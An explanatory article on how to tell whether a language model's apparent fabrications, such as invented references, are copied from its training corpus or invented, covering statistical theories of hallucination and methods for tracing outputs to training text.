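# When apparent AI fabrications are memorized training text

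## Five explanations for an output that looks made up

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text in response to written requests. Their outputs sometimes include scholarly references that no library holds, software packages that nobody wrote, and wrong names, dates and quotations. People usually call such outputs hallucinations and assume that the model invented them. That assumption can be wrong for several reasons. For example, the item may exist, or somebody may have made the mistake years earlier on a web page that became part of the model's training text. A model copies and invents text through the same steps, so telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of how it learns and produces text.

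### How a model learns and produces text

Developers train a language model in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses a very large collection of text called the training corpus, much of it gathered from the web. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the model in order. At each point the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its calculations) to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable next time. The second stage, post-training, adjusts the same weights further so that the model answers questions instead of just continuing a text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that developers often also use this stage to reduce falsehoods.

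Training leaves behind a set of weights. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, stress that the weights encode information about the corpus very differently from the way a database stores records. Even a model's builders usually cannot tell where in it a particular piece of information is.

To produce text, the software runs the model on the prompt and obtains a probability for each possible next token. A decoding procedure picks one token and adds it to the end of the text, and the cycle starts again on the longer text. The simplest procedure always takes the most probable token. Others draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that one prompt can give different outputs on different runs. The probability that a particular passage of n tokens comes out is the product of the single steps:

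P(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, modest differences per token become enormous over a passage. If each token of a fifty-token passage has probability 0.99, random sampling reproduces the passage on about 60 percent of runs. At 0.7 per token, it does so about once in 55 million runs.

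Lemley and Cooper describe memorization as a sharp peak in the probabilities for certain sequences from the corpus, so that one continuation dominates. Elsewhere the probabilities spread over many candidates. For the volume number of an obscure article, dozens of numbers may be about equally probable, and the decoding procedure picks one the same way it picks the next word of a famous speech. It doesn't check a record of articles in either case, unless the developer has connected the model to a search tool. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, builds on the view that accurate recall and fabrication are outcomes of one probabilistic process. A single reference can contain both, such as a surname that was by far the most probable candidate and a page range picked from many that were about equally probable.

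### What counts as hallucination, and as memorization

Researchers have not settled on one definition of hallucination. The definition that best suits a question about sources is a model output that conflicts with established facts or with the material given to the model. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly this definition. For tasks such as summarizing, it also counts a statement as hallucinated when the supplied text does not support it, even if the statement is true.

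In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) instead define a hallucination as an output that is inconsistent with the training data or the prompt. They treat its truth as a separate matter, which they call factuality, because the two have different remedies. Abstention, where a model declines to answer when it does not know, reduces hallucination without adding knowledge, while new documents improve factuality. This definition is awkward for studying copying, because if a falsehood found in the corpus does not count as a hallucination, the share of hallucinations copied from the corpus is zero by definition.

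Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce specific items from its training data, as distinct from general patterns such as grammar or the usual layout of a reference. Verbatim memorization means exact reproduction. Researchers commonly test for it by prompting the model with the opening of a training passage and checking whether the output matches the rest token for token. Near-verbatim memorization allows small differences, such as a comma in place of a semicolon, up to a limit set by convention. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of Google models, calls a continuation approximately memorized if it matches the original up to an edit distance of 10 percent. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other.

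Factual memorization, as *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term, occurs when a model's output has the same meaning as a training text but completely different wording. The paper tests for it with questions about facts that appeared in training only inside longer documents. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) excludes this kind and reserves "memorization" for exact or near-exact copies. It defines memorization as a property of the trained model, regurgitation as an output that repeats training text exactly or nearly so, and extraction as regurgitation that a user deliberately tries to obtain. A model may therefore have memorized text that no prompt has yet made it output.

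None of these tests quite settles whether a given training document mattered. A model would probably produce a short, common phrase even if one particular page had not been in the corpus. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), lists a stricter notion called counterfactual memorization, which is how much the model's predictions change if developers leave the example out of training. This is the most convincing standard, but it takes the most compute because it requires training further models.

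### One reference, five histories

Suppose a user asks a model for a reference on how great grey owls hunt in snow, and the model outputs "Halvorsen and Pike (1994), Snow depth and hunting success in the great grey owl, *Northern Ornithology* 12". This reference is a fictitious example. The user searches a large scholarly database and finds nothing. Any of five explanations could be correct.

The output may be a false alarm, which is a real item that someone wrongly labelled as invented because a check did not find it. For example, the paper may exist in a small regional journal that the database does not index. A broad definition of hallucination can make false alarms more likely. In *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, a survey of hallucination research, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) treat all unverifiable content as hallucination to keep the standard clear, though they acknowledge that others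 disagree. Under that rule, a real paper that is merely hard to find counts as a hallucination.

The output may be a copied error, which is a false statement or nonexistent item that the training corpus already contained. The paper may never have existed, but a birdwatching site listed it in a bibliography and the model reproduced the entry. Zhang and colleagues note that developers collect pretraining text from the web automatically, in quantities that make it hard to weed out fabricated and outdated material. Some copied errors are accidents of digitization or translation, such as "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless phrase that sounds scientific.

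The output may be misplaced text, which is training text that the model reproduces in a context where it is wrong. For example, a citation to a nonexistent paper may come from a university's guide to citing sources, whose writer invented the paper to show students how to punctuate a reference. The citation wasn't an error in the guide, because readers knew it was an example. A model can also reproduce a module name that works only inside one programmer's own project.

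The output may be a recombination of real details. In that case, Halvorsen and Pike are real ornithologists, another researcher wrote an article with that title, and the journal exists, but no paper combines all three. Niimi gives a real case from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Asked for papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that sorts customers by how recently they buy, how often they buy and how much they spend, the model returned a nonexistent article in the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*. The journal is real, and Niimi matched two of the authors' names to one genuine study and the opening of the title to another. The rest of the title and the numerical details were fictitious, so recombination explains only part of even this fairly clear case.

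Or the line may be a sourceless invention, in which case no search finds the paper, the pair of authors, the title or any other distinctive part of it. Words like "snow" and "owl" don't count as distinctive, because every corpus contains them. This verdict is provisional in a way the others are not, because a better search, or access to a corpus that the developer keeps private, could still turn up a source.

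The reference looks the same under all five explanations, so only evidence from outside the output, in public records and in the training corpus, can tell them apart.

### Truth and presence in the corpus

That evidence bears on two separate questions: whether the output is true, and whether it was in the training data. Bang and colleagues use the Olympic Games to show that the answers can differ. A model whose training data ended in September 2023, asked late in 2024 about the latest Summer Games, answers Tokyo. This is out of date and therefore false, but it agrees with everything in the training data. In another of their examples, the prompt contains a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is the true location but contradicts the document.

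Novelty is also a poor guide to falsehood, since many new statements are true. The theoretical paper *Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) uses "innovation" for the probability that a model assigns to statements absent from its training data. Its mathematical framework has no semantic notion of truth. It treats anything the source of the corpus can produce as a fact, so it cannot represent an error copied from the training data. That simplification is reasonable for proving theorems, but anyone who applies the results to real corpora has to remember it.

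The question about the corpus is usually harder to answer. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that using popular collections of trivia questions to test consistency with training data would require evidence that the pretraining data can answer every question, and that in general nobody has established this.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it has high likelihood on the model's training distribution. Its questions invite popular misconceptions, such as the belief that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues contrasted these with errors like a wrong product for 1241 × 123, which arise because the model has not learned the pattern well enough. They therefore expected larger models, which fit their training text more closely, to make fewer arithmetic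 errors but repeat more misconceptions. An imitative falsehood is a copied error that many people have repeated in many wordings. A fictitious paper copied from a single website would be a copied error too, but hardly an imitative falsehood.

### The Type A, B and C labels

Ravichander and colleagues proposed the labels that later work on the sources of hallucination most needs to know. Their HALoGEN is a benchmark, a standard set of test prompts, with 10,923 prompts for nine kinds of task. After collecting false statements from models, they searched large text collections for related material and labelled the errors as follows:

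- Type A: the corpus held the correct fact, yet the model still got it wrong.
- Type B: the corpus held a false version of the fact, or the model lifted a statement out of its original document and so stripped it of the meaning it had there.
- Type C: neither a correct nor an incorrect fact was there, and the model over-generalized.

| Explanation | Is the output true? | Was it in the corpus? | HALoGEN label |
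|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Yes | Often, though not necessarily | None, as there is no error |
| Copied error | No | Yes, already as an error | B |
| Misplaced text | Not as an answer to this request | Yes, where it made sense | B |
| Recombination | No | Only in parts | No clear place |
| Sourceless invention | No | No source found | C |

Type A has no row because it can overlap with the others. The label means that the corpus contained better material, but it doesn't identify the source of the wrong answer. Ravichander and colleagues say an error can be both Type A and Type B when the corpus contains both the right fact and the wrong one. Their example is a corpus with accurate news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy sites claiming he was born in Kenya. In the owl case, a genuine article on the subject anywhere in the corpus would make the error Type A, wherever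 the false reference came from.

Recombination fits badly for another reason. A recombined reference as a whole was absent from the corpus, which points to C, but "over-generalized" is an odd description of a reference whose every part is genuine. HALoGEN's check would also miss some of these cases because it verifies a reference by its title, so a real title with the wrong authors would pass.

The tests for assigning these labels also differ by task. An invented software package counts as Type B if its name appears in the corpus. A false statement about where a US senator studied counts only if the senator's name and the wrong college occur together and the false claim follows from at least some of a sample of ten documents. For an imaginary meeting between historical figures, both names need only appear in the same document, which is weak evidence that any text described a meeting. Type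 B therefore means something slightly different in each task, which limits what comparing its frequency across tasks can show.

### Why two literatures

Research on memorization and research on hallucination developed largely separately because they began from different worries. Cooper and Grimmelmann observe that almost all early work on memorization in generative models was about privacy, and copyright followed once publishers and authors began to sue. In both cases the harm comes from accurate copying. A leaked telephone number, for example, does damage because it is correct. Memorization researchers therefore compare outputs with training text and have little reason to ask whether the text is true. Hallucination researchers worry about reliability, so they compare outputs with an encyclopedia or a database. They can do this without seeing the training corpus, which is secret for most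 commercial models.

Memorization research has the same split. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes work on literal reproduction, which is tied to privacy and data leakage, from work on the facts that models retain. As late as September 2026, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues wrote in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that earlier studies had examined privacy and factual accuracy only separately. The title of a later paper, *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026), combines the two subjects.

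## What statistical theory predicts about errors and memorized facts

A language model can produce falsehoods even if every sentence in its training corpus is true. In May 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. Statistical theory explains why training on text leads to such guesses, and it predicts a minimum error rate for some kinds of fact. That minimum is probably low for references to publications, even though false references are among the best-known hallucinations.

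### Estimating what the corpus leaves out

The argument starts from the problem of using a sample from a large population to estimate the probability that the next draw will be something new. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, is the fraction of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. This works because any item in the sample could have been drawn last, and it would have been new only if the sample held no other copy of it.

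Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied this estimate to training corpora. They considered arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. One of their examples is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Arithmetic is different because a model can learn its rules.

Suppose that 20 percent of the arbitrary facts in a corpus are singletons, meaning they appear exactly once. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 20 percent of the facts in further text from the same source would be new. A model that predicts text well has to be calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast. Similarly, Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability occur, on average, with that same probability in natural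 text. Such a model therefore gives about 20 percent of its probability to statements it has never seen. Nothing in the corpus distinguishes the true unseen statements from the false ones, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of that 20 percent goes to falsehoods.

The singletons serve only to estimate how much is missing from the corpus. The result does not mean that models garble the facts they saw only once. Kalai and Vempala also describe a calibrated procedure that memorizes every fact in the corpus, including the singletons, and still produces falsehoods at close to the singleton rate. Perfect memorization doesn't prevent these errors because they concern facts that the corpus never contained.

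### The bound, with an example

In 2025 Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". For N training examples, their bound holds with a probability of at least 99 percent:

error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N. |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. The third term accounts for random variation in the sample and shrinks as N grows. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration.

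If a corpus contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them are about someone whose birthday appears nowhere else, the singleton rate is 2,000/10,000, or 20 percent. A base model (a model after pretraining only) that does not abstain should then be expected to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This figure applies to questions about the same mix of people as in the corpus. If users ask mostly about celebrities, whose birthdays appear many times, the error rate will be lower.

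The 20 percent is only the leading term of the lower bound on the error rate. Each birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the second term subtracts only about half a percentage point. With 10,000 statements, the third term subtracts about 90 points, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative. With a billion statements and the same singleton rate, the third term subtracts only about half a point, leaving a minimum error rate of about 19 percent before subtracting the term for miscalibration. The bound is also close to the best possible, since Kalai and colleagues give an efficient, calibrated algorithm whose error rate is barely above the singleton rate when the number of statements is large.

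### Writing a statement and judging one

The 2025 proof has a second part that covers more than arbitrary facts. It links producing text to a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. The test set for this task is half true statements and half errors chosen at random. Any language model can serve as the judge: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and reject it otherwise. |E| is now the number of all plausible errors and |V| the number of valid statements. Then:

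error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the judge − |V|/|E| − δ

The judge can fail in two ways. If it accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a fairly high probability and will sometimes produce it. If it rejects a true statement, the model has given that statement too little probability. A calibrated model assigns the right total probability to statements below the threshold, so when the true ones get too little, the false ones must get the rest. No judge can do better than chance on birthdays that are missing from the corpus, so its error rate on them is near one half, and the model's is near 1.

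The result depends on δ being small. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining makes it small, because if δ were not zero, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its score on the training objective. This fits OpenAI's published tests on multiple-choice questions, in which GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training.

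The bound therefore applies to base models, while nearly everyone uses post-trained ones. Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can abstain. Under similar assumptions, Das and Srivastava proved that a model that gives probability to statements outside its training data will, with high probability, hallucinate whether or not it is calibrated, and that more data alone cannot prevent this. In this framework, a model that only repeats its training text makes no errors, so regurgitation and invention are alternatives.

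Several of the assumptions do not hold for real corpora. Kalai and Vempala assume independent, error-free documents with at most one fact each, and a world that does not change. They also assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which fails wherever facts follow a pattern, as with someone who eats the same lunch every day. Most of these simplifications make the model's task easier, so dropping them should usually raise the error rate, though Kalai and Vempala concede that some could have the opposite effect. For example, several related facts in one document might make hallucination less likely. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that follow-up experiments on actual models largely corroborate the link between hallucination, singleton rate and calibration.

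### Errors that the corpus already contains

The proofs assume an error-free corpus, so every falsehood they count has no false source. These are Type C errors in HALoGEN's terms. The theory treats each fact as a single unit with no parts, so it cannot distinguish recombined facts from inventions that have no source.

Kalai and colleagues (2025) discuss errors copied from training data as a separate source of error, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out". They note that large corpora often contain many factual errors, that base models may replicate them, and that post-training reduces some of them, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. They don't analyze copied errors formally because they regard the statistics as self-evident. Their 2026 article adds only that errors in the training data may raise the hallucination rate.

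The main bound can't be used to calculate the share of errors that were copied, because it only sets a minimum error rate. If a base model gets 30 percent of birthdays wrong when the singleton rate is 20 percent, the other ten points could come from copying, but they could also come from a badly fitted model or unusual questions. Post-training may then remove more of one kind of error than the other. Only evidence about particular outputs and the training corpus can establish the proportions.

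### Why invented references are a harder case

Kalai and Vempala expected few references to be singletons, meaning facts that appear only once in the training data. People publish to be noticed, and even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on institutional web pages and in several indexes. Kalai and Vempala concluded that, except for very recent papers, there is no statistical reason for pretraining to produce false references.

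Models still make these errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year. These errors are consistent with the theory, because a minimum near zero is compatible with any error rate, but they must have another cause. Kalai and Vempala suggested limited capacity. The 2026 article similarly attributes the errors to poor representation, noting that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles built from the same training data. A poor representation can cause errors even when no information is missing, as happens when models count letters. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Models receive the word as tokens such as D/EEP/SEE/K, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, counts correctly.

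If the premise about references is right, a model that invents one has usually had ample chance to learn real ones. This makes failed recall a more plausible explanation than missing information, and it is also a reason to check whether the reference was copied from somewhere or is real. But Kalai and Vempala inferred the premise from how academics behave and did not count references in a corpus. Later comparisons of citation counts with accuracy test it more directly. Developers also remove duplicate text before training, and a paper's title may appear in ten documents while its page range appears in only one.

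Some requests have no correct answer, but the 2025 model assumes that every question has exactly one. A request for a study proving something that nobody has studied is therefore outside the model. It is closer to Kalai and Vempala's example of a prompt with no factual completion, "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named".

### What a limited memory stores best

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, turn the idea of limited capacity into a theorem. They rule out missing information as a cause of error by assuming a closed world, in which anything not among the training facts counts as false. A system with enough memory could then be right every time, and they ask what a system with too little memory should do.

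In the theorem's setting, a small random subset of a vast number of plausible claims are facts. The system stores information about the facts, and later it receives a claim and returns a confidence score between 0 and 1. The penalty for error is logarithmic, so it grows very large when a confident score is wrong. The theorem gives the minimum memory per fact as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of scores on facts and on non-facts. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The result is called a rate-distortion theorem because it relates the amount of storage to the amount of error.

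One might expect the best strategy to be forgetting some facts, or giving doubtful claims a middling score. It is neither. The unique optimum gives every fact the same high score and most non-facts a score of zero, but gives a fraction q of the non-facts exactly the same high score as the facts. The cost is:

memory per fact = log₂(1/q) bits

Each further bit per fact halves q. At 20 bits per fact, q is about one in a million. If the facts are 10,000 of the ten trillion possible 13-digit numbers, about ten million false numbers still get the same score as the true ones. Any cut-off strict enough to exclude them would exclude the facts too. Programmers accept a similar trade-off when they use Bloom filters, compact data structures that test whether an item is in a set and sometimes wrongly indicate that it is.

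Guo and Li tested the prediction by training small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, to recognize 15,145 random strings of letters. Some false strings scored as high as the true ones. In the model with one parameter per string, the measured divergence was about 12 percent above the theoretical minimum. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model, on either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs in the test had realistic publisher prefixes. Across twelve runs, the divergence was 14 to 22 percent above the minimum, with no clear difference between ISBNs and random numbers.

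This is the best available account of how a model could invent references when the real ones are common in its corpus. It also implies that a model's high confidence is weak evidence that a reference exists. But applying it to chatbots takes some extrapolation. Guo and Li trained their models on labelled facts and non-facts, while pretraining text seldom comes with labelled falsehoods. Their models also judged ready-made claims rather than writing their own. And real titles follow patterns, unlike random strings. Guo and Li argue that even a model with billions of parameters can be short of memory, because random facts compete for space with language and reasoning, which matter more to the training objective. That is plausible, but there is no simple way to measure how much memory a commercial model devotes to references.

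### Interference between stored items

Guo and Li's theorem gives the number of false items that a compact memory accepts but doesn't describe them. *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (Hoover, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies a kind of memory in which false items are mixtures of real ones. An associative memory stores items as points in a space and assigns an energy to every location. Retrieval starts from a cue and moves toward lower energy until it reaches a low point, which is the output.

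In their design, each stored item affects the energy only within a certain radius. Where these regions overlap, the average of the items can also become a low point. For example, suppose a memory stores two items on a line, at 0 and 1, each with a radius of 0.8. A cue at 0.1 leads to 0 and a cue at 0.9 leads to 1, so the memory recalls both exactly. A cue at 0.4 is within reach of both and leads to 0.5, which nobody stored. With random points in more dimensions, Hoover and colleagues found settings that produced orders of magnitude more of these extra memories than stored items. With 40 compressed photographs, the system recalled every original and also produced new images, many plausible but blurry.

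Hoover and colleagues themselves draw a parallel with hallucination, in which two or more stored facts interfere and the system settles on something that resembles a fact but was never stored. This would be a natural mechanism for recombination, but so far it is only an analogy, because they tested synthetic points and images, not language models. In the more common design, whose mathematics is closer to that of transformers, new low points form only when stored items merge and can no longer be recalled exactly. Averaging also matches splicing imperfectly, because it would blend every detail, whereas the false marketing reference that Niimi traced kept pieces of real papers intact.

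The account makes a testable prediction. In the example, deleting the item at 1 also removes the false memory at 0.5. If recombined references arise in the same way, a model retrained without one of the real source papers should stop producing the false reference.

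## Methods for tracing an output to training text

Researchers tend to start by searching the training corpus, because retraining a large model to find the origin of one false reference is usually too expensive to justify. Text search can prove that certain words occur in the corpus. Gradient methods estimate how much each training document pushed the model toward an output, and retraining without a document measures what changes. All three methods require access to the corpus, which mostly limits them to open-corpus models such as OLMo, a family from the Allen Institute for AI.

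### How to search trillions of tokens

Scanning several trillion tokens for every query would be far too slow. A suffix array avoids this by sorting the corpus in advance. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of the text. Suppose the whole corpus is one sentence, "the owl hunts the vole", with its words numbered from 0. In alphabetical order, its five suffixes are:

| Starting position | Suffix |
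|---|---|
| 2 | hunts the vole |
| 1 | owl hunts the vole |
| 0 | the owl hunts the vole |
| 3 | the vole |
| 4 | vole |

The suffix array is the left-hand column: 2, 1, 0, 3, 4. Suffixes that begin with the same string are next to each other, so all occurrences of that string form one block, as the two occurrences of "the" at positions 0 and 3 do. To find a block, the software checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the string, and repeats. This takes about 40 steps for a corpus of a trillion tokens. The number of suffixes in the block is the number of times the string occurs.

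Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built such an index for *Infini-gram*, covering four public corpora with about 5 trillion tokens in total. It uses 7 bytes per token, two for the token and five for its entry in the array. Indexing 1.4 trillion tokens took one machine about two days. After that, counting a string's occurrences took less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the string was.

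### From an output to highlighted passages

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) extended this index to trace whole answers from OLMo models. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, including the post-training data. It works in five steps.

The first step finds the longest matches. Suppose the corpus is still the one sentence about the vole, and the model writes "at night the owl hunts the mouse". The software looks up the rest of the output starting from each word in turn. When the full string isn't in the corpus, its closest match must be one of the two entries on either side of where it would have gone. For example, "the owl hunts the mouse" would go just before "the owl hunts the vole", and the two share their first four words. The matches starting from "owl", "hunts" and the second "the" fall inside that one, so the software drops them. The other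 words match nothing, which leaves one span, "the owl hunts the". It doesn't include "mouse", the word a fact-checker would most want to trace.

The tool also ends a span at a full stop or line break. References contain many full stops, so even an entry the model copied whole will usually show up as several shorter matches.

The second step keeps the most distinctive spans. The software multiplies together the corpus frequencies of a span's tokens and keeps the spans with the smallest products, one for every 20 tokens of the answer. Two words with a frequency of one in a million each rank above four words that each make up 1 percent of the corpus, because their product is one in a trillion rather than one in 100 million. The third step retrieves up to ten documents for each span, and the fourth merges overlapping spans. The last step ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula,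 using the user's prompt plus the model's answer as the query. BM25 scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight.

In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds. The language model GPT-4o rated the documents from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match). The top document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. About 37 percent of the top documents scored below 2, the threshold for counting as relevant. The ratings reflect a document's topic, not whether it supports the answer.

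In a case study on fact-checking, OLMo linked Seattle's Space Needle to the 1962 World's Fair, and OLMoTrace showed training documents with the same wording. A user could open one, follow its link to the original web page and judge how reliable that page was. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, similarly describes OLMoTrace as more a retrieval tool than an attribution method. That seems right, because the model might have written the same sentence without any one of those documents.

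Merging overlapping spans can also make a recombination look like regurgitation. Suppose the corpus contains a second sentence, "the cat hunts the mouse". Now "hunts the mouse" matches too, and it overlaps with "the owl hunts the". The tool would highlight "the owl hunts the mouse" as one passage, although neither sentence contains it. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) describes SimpleTrace, a tool that follows the same procedure but merges spans only if the combined text also occurs in the corpus.

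Other searches, such as BM25, rank documents by shared words without requiring an unbroken string. They often retrieve documents on the right subject that don't support the claim, or even contradict it. *FASTTRACK* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2024) measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of retrieved documents that are correct with the share of correct documents that the search retrieves. BM25 scored 0.40 on a set of facts from an encyclopedia. Having a language model check whether each candidate supported the claim raised the score to 0.72.

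### Estimating influence from gradients

A document can affect an output without sharing a phrase with it. Influence functions estimate this effect by asking how the output's probability would change if the developer had trained the model without that document. The formula is:

influence of z on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training document and q is the output under investigation. L is the loss, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability. The gradient ∇L has one number for each weight in the model, showing how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. H, the Hessian, is a square table that describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The ᵀ means the last step multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results.

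The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The gradient of z shows the direction in which training on z pushed the weights. The inverse Hessian turns this into an estimate of how the final weights would differ without z, and the gradient of q turns that difference into a change in the loss on the output. A large positive result means removing z should make the output less probable.

Nobody can compute this formula exactly for a large model. For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian has 64 quintillion entries, and the method also needs a gradient for every document in the corpus. Researchers therefore compress the gradients and replace the Hessian with something simpler. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note that the usual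 fixes change what the formula estimates.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first paper to apply influence functions to large language models, covering models with up to 52 billion parameters. It studied models that had only been pretrained, so it could not explain why a finished chatbot gave one answer instead of another.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched the entire pretraining corpus of an 8-billion-parameter model, which contained 365 million passages. They compared their gradient method, TrackStar, with BM25 on about 5,400 facts. BM25 returned a passage stating the fact in its top ten results for 84.5 percent of the facts, and TrackStar did so for 51.5 percent. They then trained the model for one more step on each retrieved passage. TrackStar's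 passages raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, and BM25's raised it by 0.83.

The passages that state a fact are often not the ones that affect the model most. For example, the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the passage TrackStar ranked highest was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed the city from the nationality suggested by his name.

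Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 answers marked wrong. For 28.5 percent of them, TrackStar found passages that supported the model's answer. This figure overstates the rate of copied errors, because many of these answers were true but missing from the answer key. For instance, the model said that Ricky Gervais works as an actor, but the key listed only "comedian". More often, the passages matched only part of the question, which suggests that the model guessed from partial information.

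Two studies from 2026 tested gradient methods under stricter conditions. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia, then trained another after deleting the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For less common names, they also deleted sentences that mentioned just one half. For each fact that only the first model learned, they examined the ten sentences ranked most influential. Overall, only 19 percent of these sentences mentioned both halves, while 66 percent mentioned just one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which scored high partly because the method gives more weight to a name in a very short text.

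In the other study, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on made-up functions that always return the same value, so the source documents for each fact were known. When each fact had one source document, a gradient method called TRAK found it about 90 percent of the time. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK found fewer than 10 percent of them. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test questions reduced its success to almost nothing. BM25 did well throughout because the functions had distinctive names.

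Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the loss. The usual gradient for a token with probability p is (1 − p) times the gradient of an alternative loss based on the odds. At p = 0.99, it is only a hundredth as large, so the tokens the model predicts most confidently add almost nothing to a document's score. This is a serious drawback for studying memorization, because the tokens in memorized text have probabilities near 1. Switching to the alternative loss and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of sources that one simple method found from 1 percent to 100 percent in one of the harder tests.

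Gradient methods are improving quickly, but a high score is still better treated as a lead to check than as proof of a source.

### Training again without the document

The most direct test is counterfactual memorization, the difference in performance on a text between models that trained on it and models that did not. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates a definition from 2023, which in slightly simplified notation is:

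mem(x) = average of P(A(S), x) − average of P(A(S′), x)

The text is x, S is a random subset of the corpus that contains x, and S′ is a random subset that does not. A is the training procedure, so A(S) is the model trained on S, and P measures how accurately a model reproduces x. The averages matter because two training runs can give different results by chance.

Suppose models complete a famous proverb correctly 95 percent of the time if their training data included a certain web page, and 94 percent of the time if it did not. The score is the difference, 0.01. For an obscure false reference on the same page, the rates might be 60 percent and 1 percent, for a score of 0.59. A text search would find an exact match for both, even though only the reference depends much on that page.

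Checking influence estimates by retraining takes a lot of compute, about 5,700 GPU-hours in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar. *TRAP* (2026) describes a version that needs less compute, which splits the data in half and trains one model on each half. The resulting estimate is correct on average but noisy when it comes from a single pair of models. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a stricter standard, which counts a text as memorized only if the model does better on it than the best result a model trained without it reaches at any stage of training. This makes it harder to mistake a general command of the language for memorization.

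Removing one document can also miss the cause. If five websites carry the same false reference, deleting one page leaves four copies, so each page will seem to have had almost no effect. Removing all the copies together, including reworded ones, solves this problem but requires finding them first.

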